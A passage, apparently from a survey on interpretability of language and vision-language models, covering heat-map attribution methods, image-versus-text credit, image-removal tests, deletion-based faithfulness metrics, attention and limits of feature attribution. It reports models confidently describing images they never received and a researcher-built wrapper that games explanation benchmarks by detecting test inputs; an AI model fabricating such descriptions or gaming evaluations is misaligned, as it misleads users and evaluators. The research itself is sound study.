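TAM then computes a map for every earlier word in the prompt and the caption, and averages these maps, giving more weight to words closely related to the current one. It scales the average to match the current map as closely as possible, then subtracts it from that map, which removes most of the plate from the map for "fork". Finally, a filter removes isolated bright specks by sorting the values in each 3 × 3 window and averaging them with the most weight on the middle ranks.

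The main test used 5,000 images from COCO Caption, a set of photographs with captions and human-drawn outlines of objects. For object words, Li and colleagues divided the area shared by the map and the outline by the total area they cover together. For words like "the" and "is", they measured how much of the map stayed dark. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the combined score was 39.1% for TAM and 30.1% for Grad-CAM, which is equivalent to TAM's raw map in these models. AttnLRP, which did well in its own paper's faithfulness tests, scored 16.7%. On six other models, TAM scored 5 to 11 points higher than the raw map.

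These scores measure plausibility, because they compare the map with what a person would outline. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that masking part of the image makes the model write a different caption, which leaves no fixed decision to test. But a tester can mask the image and re-score the original caption, as ContextCite does with missing sentences. TAM's map is also only loosely connected to the prediction, because no later layer uses the final vectors at the image positions. The map shows what the model would predict at those positions, and the prediction at the answer's position may have used other information.

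Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, do re-score the original words. Their method, EAGLE, divides the image into about 64 regions that follow edges and colours, and looks for a small set S that is both sufficient and necessary for the chosen words. It maximises

F(S) = Σₜ p(yₜ | only S visible) + Σₜ [1 − p(yₜ | S hidden)],

where the sums run over the chosen words yₜ, and the prompt and the earlier words stay fixed. The first sum is large if S alone is enough to produce the words, and the second is large if they become unlikely without S. Trying every set is impossible, so EAGLE starts with nothing and repeatedly adds the region that raises F the most. Ranking 64 regions takes 2,080 evaluations. Regions that add a lot to F appear bright on the map.

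Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5. They measured the word's average probability as regions were revealed in order of rank (insertion, where higher is better) and as they were hidden in the same order (deletion, where lower is better). For object words in COCO captions written by Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE scored 0.81 on insertion and 0.21 on deletion, against 0.58 and 0.32 for TAM. These scores favor EAGLE because they are nearly the same quantities as the two halves of F. In a more independent check, the brightest point fell inside the box that people drew around the object 78% of the time for EAGLE and 54% for TAM.

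On LLaVA-1.5, TAM's insertion score of 0.39 was lower than its deletion score of 0.42. A random order gives equal scores on average, so TAM's ranking was no better than chance, and its brightest point fell inside the box only 18% of the time. Li and colleagues had reported roughly the same overlap with human outlines for LLaVA-1.5 as for Qwen2-VL. EAGLE worked on all the models, but each explanation took about seven minutes with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared with five seconds for TAM.

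A third method, *AnswerMap* (2026), is faster than occlusion and works through a company's interface if the interface returns token probabilities. It cuts the image into K horizontal and K vertical bands and shows each band to the model on its own, asking whether the object or detail in question is there. If the probability of "yes" is pᵢ for row i and qⱼ for column j, the cell where they cross gets

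Mᵢⱼ = pᵢqⱼ.

An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs. Combining grids of different sizes makes the map sharper. With GPT-6-sol and the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", a single grid highlighted two trucks in the same rows, while a combination of grids that took 58 runs highlighted only the right one. If two matching objects are in different rows and columns, the map also highlights the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

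The paper compares the older and newer methods by greying out the one-eighth of the image that each method ranks highest, using questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly. TextVQA questions are about writing in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

| Region chosen by | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
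| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevance method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random choice | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On three other models, AnswerMap's lead over occlusion on TextVQA was less than one percentage point, so its main advantage there is that it needs fewer runs. *AnswerMap* also describes reliance on the image as guaranteed by construction. This is true of the map, since all the bands come with the same question and differ only in content. The guarantee doesn't extend to the original answer, because the model may recognise a truck in one band and still have answered the original question from its wording.

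### Dividing the credit between image and text

The simplest way to measure the image's importance is to remove it and see how much accuracy drops. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object that this measure fails when the model answers wrongly. A model that misreads a picture has used it, but its accuracy on that question is already zero, so removing the picture can't lower it. The measure also fails when the model must decide whether a caption fits an image. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a photograph of a dog will probably also reject it for a blank image, so the photograph seems to have had no effect.

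MM-SHAP treats image patches and words as one set of features, estimates the Shapley value φ of each, and adds up the absolute values separately for the image and the text:

Φ_image = Σ |φⱼ| over image patches, Φ_text = Σ |φⱼ| over words,

image share = Φ_image / (Φ_image + Φ_text).

If three image patches have values of +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, their absolute values sum to 1. If the absolute values for the words sum to 3, the image's share is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Absolute values prevent a patch that supports the answer from cancelling one that counts against it, so the share measures how much each part of the input moved the score, in either direction.

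In 2022, Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to models that match images with text or choose among fixed answers. On VALSE, a benchmark of captions with small errors, the average text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and 56% to 62% for versions of ALBEF. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether such models depend more on images or on text, and these results suggest that the balance varies between models.

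The generative models tested were much less balanced and relied mostly on the text. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to answers of several tokens. For each output token, they divided the Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values, so that a token with a high probability didn't dominate. They then averaged the results over the answer and added them up separately for the image and the text to get each one's share. On VQA, a standard set of questions about photographs, the text share was 85% for mPLUG-Owl3, 87% for BakLLaVA, and 89% and 97% for two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. All four models have 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024.

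When the same models explained their answers, the text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points. It fell more when they reasoned before answering than when they explained afterwards. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that relied so little on the image when answering would rely on it more when explaining. One possibility is that the explanation describes evidence that played little part in the answer. Another is that explanations contain more words for visible things, which are harder to predict without the image. The experiment used 100 examples from each dataset and can't distinguish between these possibilities.

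The image can also determine which answer the model gives even when the text share is 90%. Suppose a model is asked what colour the paint on a street is and answers "yellow". The question makes every colour word far more likely than "Tuesday", so the text can receive most of the credit for the probability of "yellow" even if the image alone determined which colour the model named. A contrastive target, such as the logit of "yellow" minus the logit of "white", would probably give the image a larger share.

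The share also depends on how the features are counted. Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into roughly as many patches as there are words in the prompt, usually 36 for the generative models. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which studies questions about videos, instead adjusts its measure for length. It found a large gap between the contributions of individual frames and of text. Adding more answer options than the usual four or five made the questions harder and increased the contribution of the video, so the reliance on text came partly from the test questions. *When Language Overrules* (2025) also reports an imbalance in favour of text, across five types of data, but measures it from attention, which is weaker evidence of influence.

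Dividing the credit for an answer between the image and the question doesn't show how the two combine. In the street example, neither is much use without the other. *MultiSHAP* (2025) therefore computes a table of interactions between every image patch and every word. The table could show that a patch of yellow paint matters because of the word "colour".

### Taking the image away

Removing the whole image tests whether the model needed it to answer. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, with and without the visual input. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without it, and medical benchmarks were among those least affected. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark without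 the images, beat all the vision-language models in the comparison on the held-out questions, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

The percentages include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro with four options, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and 48% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%, which is 33% of the accuracy with images. Asadi and colleagues propose dropping every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image, but this also drops questions that a model answered by luck. With three models, the filter removed about 75% of MMMU-Pro, while three models guessing independently at random would remove 58%. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored only 15% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter may have kept questions whose wording points to a wrong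 answer, which would make them a poor measure of visual ability.

The instructions also affect the score. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when it was told that there was no image and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of telling models to guess underestimates how many questions they can answer without the image, but they don't claim that models never use images.

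Later experiments in 2026 gave widely varying results:

- In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 57% to 94% of 960 questions correctly with the image and 49% to 60% without it.
- *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions. At least one model answered correctly without the image on 46% of them.
- In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models scored 40% to 69% on ordinary questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it.

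Format probably explains part of the difference, since a multiple-choice test rewards guesses that an open question doesn't.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) shows that an unchanged score can be misleading. It tested Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash without images. Scores fell by up to 60 percentage points on some tasks but barely changed on three. On one of those three, all the models scored zero even with the image, so their scores could not fall. Many of the other scores that held up without the image came from models giving the same frequent answer every time. Gemma4-31B reached 100% on one multiple-choice task without any images because the layout of the options revealed the answers.

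Pictures of unusual scenes are much more informative than pictures of typical ones for testing whether a model uses the image, because reliance on prior knowledge is easiest to detect when the picture contradicts that knowledge. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found that models averaged over 95% on ordinary questions without the image, because they could rely on knowing which things usually occur together. They did far worse without the image on questions about pictures with something out of place.

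A model that gives the same answer without the image may still have used the image when it had one. For example, a model could say that the grass in an ordinary photograph is green from the picture or from general knowledge. If either is enough, removing the picture doesn't change the answer. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026), which labels answers by comparing a model's responses with and without the image, treats the label only as a proxy.

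Blanking part of an image disrupts a model's answers less than removing the whole image. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA's accuracy on 300 yes-or-no questions fell from 94% to 88% and then 78% as more of the image was blacked out. With no image, which was rare in its training, the model answered "no" every time and scored 50%. Accuracy alone can't distinguish this fixed response from random guessing.

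Swapping in a different image keeps the input realistic. LXMERT depended more on text than on images (41.6 versus 32.5) according to the perceptual score, a swap-based measure, but was balanced according to MM-SHAP. A swapped image can also add misleading evidence, so a large drop may be due to both the new image and the loss of the old one. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues in which models rarely noticed that the figure had changed, even when they wrote that they would check it again.

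### Objects that are not there

A vision-language model may describe an image it was never given. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, from X-rays to street scenes, and gave them to models without the images. On average, the models described specific visual details with no sign of doubt in more than 60% of cases. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When repeatedly asked to diagnose a missing scan or skin photograph, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or no image. These descriptions can only have come from the text and from training. Because they read just like descriptions of real pictures, a detailed visual explanation is no evidence that the model used a picture.

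When a vision-language model makes something up about an image, the source is often in the image. *AnswerMap* tested Qwen3-VL-4B on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is present. Of the model's 4,006 "yes" answers, 223 were wrong. The highest value on the map tended to be lower for these wrong answers. A randomly chosen correct "yes" had a higher maximum than a randomly chosen wrong one 83% of the time.

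*AnswerMap* concludes from this that nothing in the image leads the model to invent an object, but its deletion results indicate that something in the map's top region helps produce the false answers. Greying out that region reversed 70% of them, while greying out a random region reversed only 11%.

EAGLE can identify the image regions that led a model to a wrong answer. If a model wrongly answers "yes", Chen and colleagues use "no" as the target and look for regions whose removal makes the correct answer more likely. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard in the image. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden by a fork, but reported it once the researchers covered the fork's head. When they could remove at most a tenth of the regions, EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best alternative. Researchers must already know that the answer is wrong to use EAGLE this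 way, so it can diagnose invented objects but not detect them.

### Attention to the right region

Attention weights over an image, like those over words, leave out what later layers do with the information. People often read an attention map as showing what the model used, which can make a wrong answer look well founded. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), the deeper layers of several models attended more to the part of the image containing the evidence than to the rest, whether the final answer was right or wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found the same mismatch with altered pictures, including flags, car logos and three-legged animals. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the animals' legs, its last layer attended to the legs, but the model's counts were still wrong or biased.

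These results don't show whether the model used the region and made a mistake, or hardly used it at all. *AnswerMap* tests this more directly by removing parts of the image. On GQA, removing the region with the most attention changed 3.0% of Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers, while removing a random region of the same size changed 4.5%. Much of the attention went to a few visual tokens that had nothing to do with the question. On TextVQA, the most-attended region mattered more than a random one, so the connection between attention and use depends on the task.

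*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) studied models that compute extra internal vectors before answering, which supposedly let them look at the image again. The researchers removed this extra step and changed only how the answer's attention was distributed over the visual tokens, keeping the total fixed. They tried both the pattern copied from the extra step and an equally concentrated pattern in random places. Changing the pattern affected the answers, so attention has a causal role, but the copied pattern had no reliable advantage over the random one. Even attention aimed at the correct region recovered only 49% to 60% of the answers that the extra step had made possible.

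## Do attributions to words and image regions show what the model used?

To check whether an attribution shows what a model used, researchers usually remove the words or image regions with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. That change also depends on how much of the input remains and how the model reacts to damaged text, so a good score on this test can be misleading. Other tests randomise the network's weights or train a model to rely on a known clue. A mathematical result limits what some popular methods can show, however well they do in tests.

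### Deletion tests

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations that highlight part of a text, made two measures standard. Let p(x) be the probability of the model's original answer when it receives the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

Suppose a model calls a review positive with probability 0.90. The probability falls to 0.55 without the highlighted words and to 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.35, and sufficiency is the second, 0.10. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Some papers flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures.

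An explanation that highlights the entire review gets an excellent score on both measures, so testers have to fix the number of highlighted words or try several. A *deletion curve* does the second. The tester removes words one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and averages the probability over the steps:

deletion score = (1/n) Σₖ p(x without the top k words), for k = 1 to n.

A lower deletion score is better. If removing three words in order of attribution lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.2, the score is the mean of the last three values, 0.33. An order that lowers it to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2 scores 0.53. An insertion curve starts with an empty input and adds words in the same order, and a higher score is better.

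These curves use only the ranking. Attribution scores of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 for three words get the same result as scores of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, although they assign very different importance to the first word.

### Scoring well by keeping more words

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test that uses the scores themselves. It keeps each word with a probability equal to its score sᵢ, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the word's embedding to zero. The tester then compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Let D_keep be the distance between the two sets of probabilities, D_remove the distance when each word is instead *removed* with probability sᵢ, and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

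soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀,

soft comprehensiveness = D_remove / D₀,

and higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more words, so it preserves more of the output whether or not it has found the right ones. Suppose a review has ten words, and each of two decisive words adds 0.2 to the model's score while each of the other eight adds 0.075, for a total of 1. One method gives the decisive words 0.9 and the rest 0.1. Another gives every word 0.8, which doesn't distinguish the decisive words from the rest.

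| | Selective method | Flat method |
|---|---|---|
| Words kept on average | 2.6 | 8 |
| Score preserved on average | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Score preserved when both keep 2.6 words | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The flat method wins until both have to keep the same number of words. Huang and Chan arrange this by raising each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a target π:

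(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π,

where m is the number of words. In the example, π is 0.26, the selective method needs no change, and the flat method needs an α of about 6. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The problem is just as visible in real models. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores reached 0.132 on the uncorrected soft sufficiency test, higher than all six established methods. Integrated Gradients was the best of those six, at 0.089. After the correction, random scores ranked last on average sufficiency across five datasets for both Llama and Mistral.

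The results of the corrected comprehensiveness test were less reassuring, since random scores still beat three of the established methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on both models. On one model, though, its lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and raw attention did better on average over the other four datasets. On the other model, Grad-ELLM led by 0.520 to 0.517. In the sentiment test whose full curves appear in the paper, most methods beat random scores only when the target π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan could not tell whether this was because the model needed more context to do the task or because the methods had ranked the top words wrongly.

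### Comparing with random words

Basu and Chakraborty build the comparison with random words into the measure itself. Their framework, ICE, first computes how much of the prediction the highlighted words preserve:

retention = [p(r alone) − p(empty)] / [p(x) − p(empty)].

For the "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the probability of a positive rating was 0.78 with the full text and 0.50 with none. In the worked example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give 0.72, preserving 79% of the difference. ICE then draws 50 random sets with the same number of words. The explanation's *win rate* is the share of these sets it beats, and a useless explanation should win about half the time. Since the random sets damage the text in the same way, much of the damage's effect cancels out.

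The win rate may still depend on how the missing words are handled, so ICE uses two methods. One deletes the words, and the other, retrieval infill, fills the gaps with stretches of text from other examples, avoiding words that reveal the label. Basu and Chakraborty applied both methods to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks with 500 examples each. They tested attention weights and gradients, and always kept the top 20% of tokens.

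With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful, meaning worse than random. But only two of the 18 were below 40%, and a win rate of 47% is hard to distinguish from chance. The colour scale in their charts puts 31 of the 56 combinations in the band for random performance and counts 23 as faithful. So the explanations that failed were more often uninformative than misleading.

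Deletion and infill usually agreed. On short texts, attention's win rates under the two methods differed by a median of 1.7 percentage points. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where attention won 86.4% of the time with deletion and 42.6% with infill. For Qwen on the same task, attention won 77.3% of the time with deletion and 77.5% with infill. On long film reviews, infill tended to give the higher win rate, perhaps because a review with four-fifths of its text deleted barely resembles a review.

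The wording of the prompt also affected the results. On the sentence task, GPT-2's gradient explanations had a win rate of 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. A faithfulness score for gradients on GPT-2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the task and the method of removal.

Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether faithful explanations matched the ones people would give. For the sentence task, human annotators had marked the words that justified each answer. The researchers measured how much each explanation overlapped with these words, and correlated this overlap with the win rate for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. All six correlations, one for attention and one for gradients on each model, were between −0.02 and 0.04, so agreement with people can't replace a test of faithfulness. However, the result comes from a single task, and noise in either measure would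 push a correlation towards zero.

### Testing heat maps

The same tests work for vision-language models, with image regions in place of words. EAGLE's insertion and deletion scores are curves of this kind, and *AnswerMap*'s comparison of methods is a comprehensiveness test. Every method in that comparison hides the same share of the image, which is the control Huang and Chan had to add for text. TAM did poorly on LLaVA-1.5 in EAGLE's test despite its overlap with human outlines. This is consistent with ICE's result on plausibility.

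*AnswerMap* covers random regions as a control, just as ICE uses random words. This control is especially important for yes-or-no questions, because a model that tends to answer "no" whenever an image looks damaged could change its "yes" when any region is covered. In *AnswerMap*'s test, covering random regions reversed few of the false "yes" answers, so a general reaction to grey patches can't explain why covering the map's top regions reversed most of them.

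### Inputs the model has never seen

Deletion tests share the main weakness of interventions in general, which is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. When a review is missing words or a photograph has grey squares, the probability may drop only because the input is strange.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploits this weakness deliberately. A wrapper around a classifier detects whether the input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text with those words removed, and adjusts the classifier's confidence to suit the test. Predictions on complete texts, and therefore accuracy, stay the same. On a dataset of medical evidence, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65. Ordinary models have no such wrapper, but the experiment shows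 that a model's behaviour on damaged inputs can be almost independent of its behaviour on real ones.

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to test attribution methods. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels in every image of a dataset, replaced the top-ranked ones with an average colour, and trained a new network on the altered images. If the method had found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Unfamiliar inputs can't be the reason, because the network trained on the altered images. Many popular methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image did much better.

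Retraining answers the objection, but ROAR then measures how much information about the label remains in the data, while an attribution describes one particular network. Suppose "superb" and "five stars" both occur in every positive review, and the original network relied only on "superb". A correct attribution would lead the tester to remove "superb", but the new network would learn from "five stars" and lose no accuracy. A newer method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes the model on damaged inputs before the test instead of retraining it from scratch. This keeps the model closer to the original, but as Basu and Chakraborty note, the method needs access to the weights and a new round of fine-tuning for each dataset.

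A more ambitious reply is to include missing words in training from the start, as Madsen and colleagues did with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model. It learns to restore tokens that a mask symbol has replaced, so the symbol comes to mean "no information here". An ordinary language model, trained only to predict the next token, has no such symbol. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced words in GPT-2's input with a mask token, the win rate of attention fell from 59.8% to about 13%.

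The two conditions in Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness can be stated more exactly for interventions such as masking one word:

- *Agreement*: the attribution predicts the effect of each intervention closely enough, |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ. Here Δℓ is the observed change in the logit, Δℓ̂ is the change that the attribution implied beforehand, and ξ is the tolerance.
- *Validity*: training prepared the model for these interventions.

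A gradient can fail the first condition because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. Deleting words from an ordinary model's input fails the second. Madsen and colleagues masked the user's words as well as the reply during instruction training, so that masked prompts would be familiar to the model. LLaDA, an earlier diffusion model, was trained with only the reply masked at this stage.

Steerling-8B's input attributions do not fully benefit from this, because they use Integrated Gradients along a path from the mask's embedding to the real word's. Training included only the two ends of this path, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as consisting of states from training. A vector halfway between the mask and "gorgeous" is as unusual an input for this model as a zeroed embedding is for others. The paper's four interpretability metrics all concern concepts, so none measures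 whether the input attributions predict the effect of masking a word. Masking the words one at a time and re-scoring the answer would meet both conditions directly, but would require an extra run for each word.

The results for concepts are better documented. After the main training and a shorter second stage, the concept part of the network accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to each logit. A language model rated how well the concepts' labels matched their most strongly associated words, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5. In smaller versions of the model, all four metrics improved as computing power increased.

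Masking also hurt performance. During the main training run, Madsen and colleagues gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked halfway through and then fell by about a quarter. A further 150 billion tokens of training, with masking spread evenly over all levels and more mathematics and code, raised it from 29.8% to 46.4%. Llama 3 8B, which was trained with far more computing power, scores 65.4%. A separate system also had to annotate more than a trillion tokens to provide the concept labels, although input attribution needs only the masking.

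None of this helps explain a model that already exists. Madsen had earlier added masked inputs during fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. But fine-tuning changes the model, so an explanation of the new version may not hold for the old one.

### Tests that don't remove anything

If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, destroying that knowledge should change the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in 2018 by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the heat maps before and after. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, still produced nearly the same outlines after the upper layers were randomized. Its maps looked convincing because they traced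 the edges in the picture, much as a simple edge detector would. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can have a milder form of this problem, because the picture remains visible in the product.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a method is faithful. A method that returns random noise passes because its maps always change. Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that a faithful method can also fail. When only the upper layers are randomized, strong activations in the lower layers still tend to have a large influence on the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its original pattern.

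Testers who plant a shortcut in the training data know which words an attribution method should identify. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up words into training texts so that these words determined the label. They trained classifiers on the altered texts, confirmed that the classifiers relied on the planted words, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words first. Some of the most popular versions of these methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts. The best method depended on the model and the type of shortcut, so Bastings and colleagues recommended repeating the test for each new combination.

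This is the most direct of the tests because it requires no assumptions about damaged inputs. But planted shortcuts are simpler than most of what a language model learns, so a method that can find one nonsense word that determines the answer may still miss a decision that depends on twenty ordinary words.

Comparing methods with one another needs neither a shortcut nor access to the training data. A common measure is the overlap between their highest-ranked features:

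agreement = (number of features in the top k of both methods) / k.

Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that popular attribution methods often disagree, and that the practitioners they interviewed had no principled way of choosing between them. Part of the disagreement comes from treating the same number of words, k, as important in every text. Kamp and colleagues found in 2023 that methods agree more when k varies from text to text, as Basu and Chakraborty note.

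When two attributions disagree, they can't both be correct measures of the same thing, but they may measure different things. Agreement proves even less. For example, when either of two passages is enough to produce an answer, leave-one-out and gradient × input both indicate that neither passage matters.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers have long disputed whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In 2019, Jain and Wallace examined text classifiers that combined attention with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Their main findings, as summarised by Shilpika and colleagues, were that the weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of importance and that very different weights could lead to similar predictions. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention does not explain a prediction, since a different pattern of attention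 would have suggested a different reason for the same answer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that this requirement was too strict. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights one text at a time, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. But a network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so an alternative that works for one text may not occur in any model that training could produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. They partly succeeded, but the alternative weights were less useful to a simpler network than the original ones. On some datasets, giving every word equal attention worked about as well as using the learned weights, so attention could not explain much there.

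The two sides partly meant different things by "explanation". A model may have used its attention weights even if another route leads to the same answer, but the weights alone can't show that they were necessary. In ICE's deletion tests on modern language models, attention averaged over all layers and heads had a win rate above 60% in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 7 of 28 for gradients. This makes attention a useful first guess about which words matter, but it is too unreliable to settle the question for a single answer.

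### A limit on what attributions can show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that better tests can't remove. The theorem applies to methods whose attributions satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as an advantage.

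An attribution that satisfies completeness may not show whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. With a single feature, completeness forces the attribution to be f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If x = 1, x′ = 0, f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0, the attribution is 1. As the feature goes from 0.9 to 1.1, one model's output might rise from 0.9 to 1.1, while another's might fall from 1.1 to 0.9. The attribution is 1 for both models, although raising the feature slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

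The theorem extends this to any number of features and to any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. Let *sensitivity* be the probability of recognising one behaviour and *specificity* the probability of recognising the other, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that looks only at the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

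The proof mainly assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about, and that the model is flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range, as neural networks generally are. It also assumes that features vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that it carries over to discrete features with more than a few values. The theorem does not directly cover words that are simply present or absent, but a similar problem arises with them. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients gave ½ to each of two passages both when the model needed the two together and when either was enough.

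A guarantee that covers every possible model is a demanding standard, and trained networks might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and suitable baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 indicated the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

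The image results provide little evidence about heat maps, because the features were single pixels and slightly changing one pixel rarely matters. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test language or vision-language models.

Several cases fall outside the theorem. For a linear model, the usual methods recover the weights exactly. The gradient reliably shows how the output responds to very small changes, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this because they also depend on the model's behaviour far away at the baseline. Leave-one-out isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it directly measures the effect of removing one feature. More generally, anyone with a precise question can run the model on the relevant inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this always works if the output can't change too abruptly, but it may take many runs. Detecting whether a model reacts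 to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, for example, could take about 20,000.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can't represent some very simple functions in which one group of features is correlated. Scores for whole groups can represent these functions, and the interactions that SPEX looks for are based on the same idea.

### Do highlights help people?

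An explanation might pass all these tests and still not help anyone. In a controlled study from 2020, Hase and Bansal measured whether explanations helped people predict what a model would do. Participants first studied examples of a classifier's inputs and outputs, with or without explanations. They then predicted its output for new inputs, or how its output would change after an edit to the input. The new inputs came without explanations, so participants could not infer the answer from a highlight.

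The study tested five kinds of explanation on film reviews and tables of personal data. LIME helped people predict the classifier's outputs for tables but had no clear benefit for text. The only other method with a clear effect compared the input with similar examples. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

Highlights can also make a model's mistakes harder to catch. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI system's answers to sentiment questions and law-school admission questions, with or without explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the human–AI teams more accurate.

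## How are the features inside a model found and named?

Attributing a model's answer to words or image regions doesn't show how the model processed them. To describe that processing, researchers need units inside the network that people can name. Neurons are the obvious candidates because every network already has them. But for years most researchers thought neurons were too muddled to use, so they trained second networks to find better units. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons are good enough after all. Two other methods from that year translate an activation vector directly into words.

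### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. For many neurons, these inputs have no obvious theme. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Experiments on neurons of this kind found no common property that explains such responses. If the neuron detected sleekness, for instance, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. Researchers call these neurons *polysemantic*. Crediting a decision to one of them explains little, since its activation could stand for any of the things it responds to.

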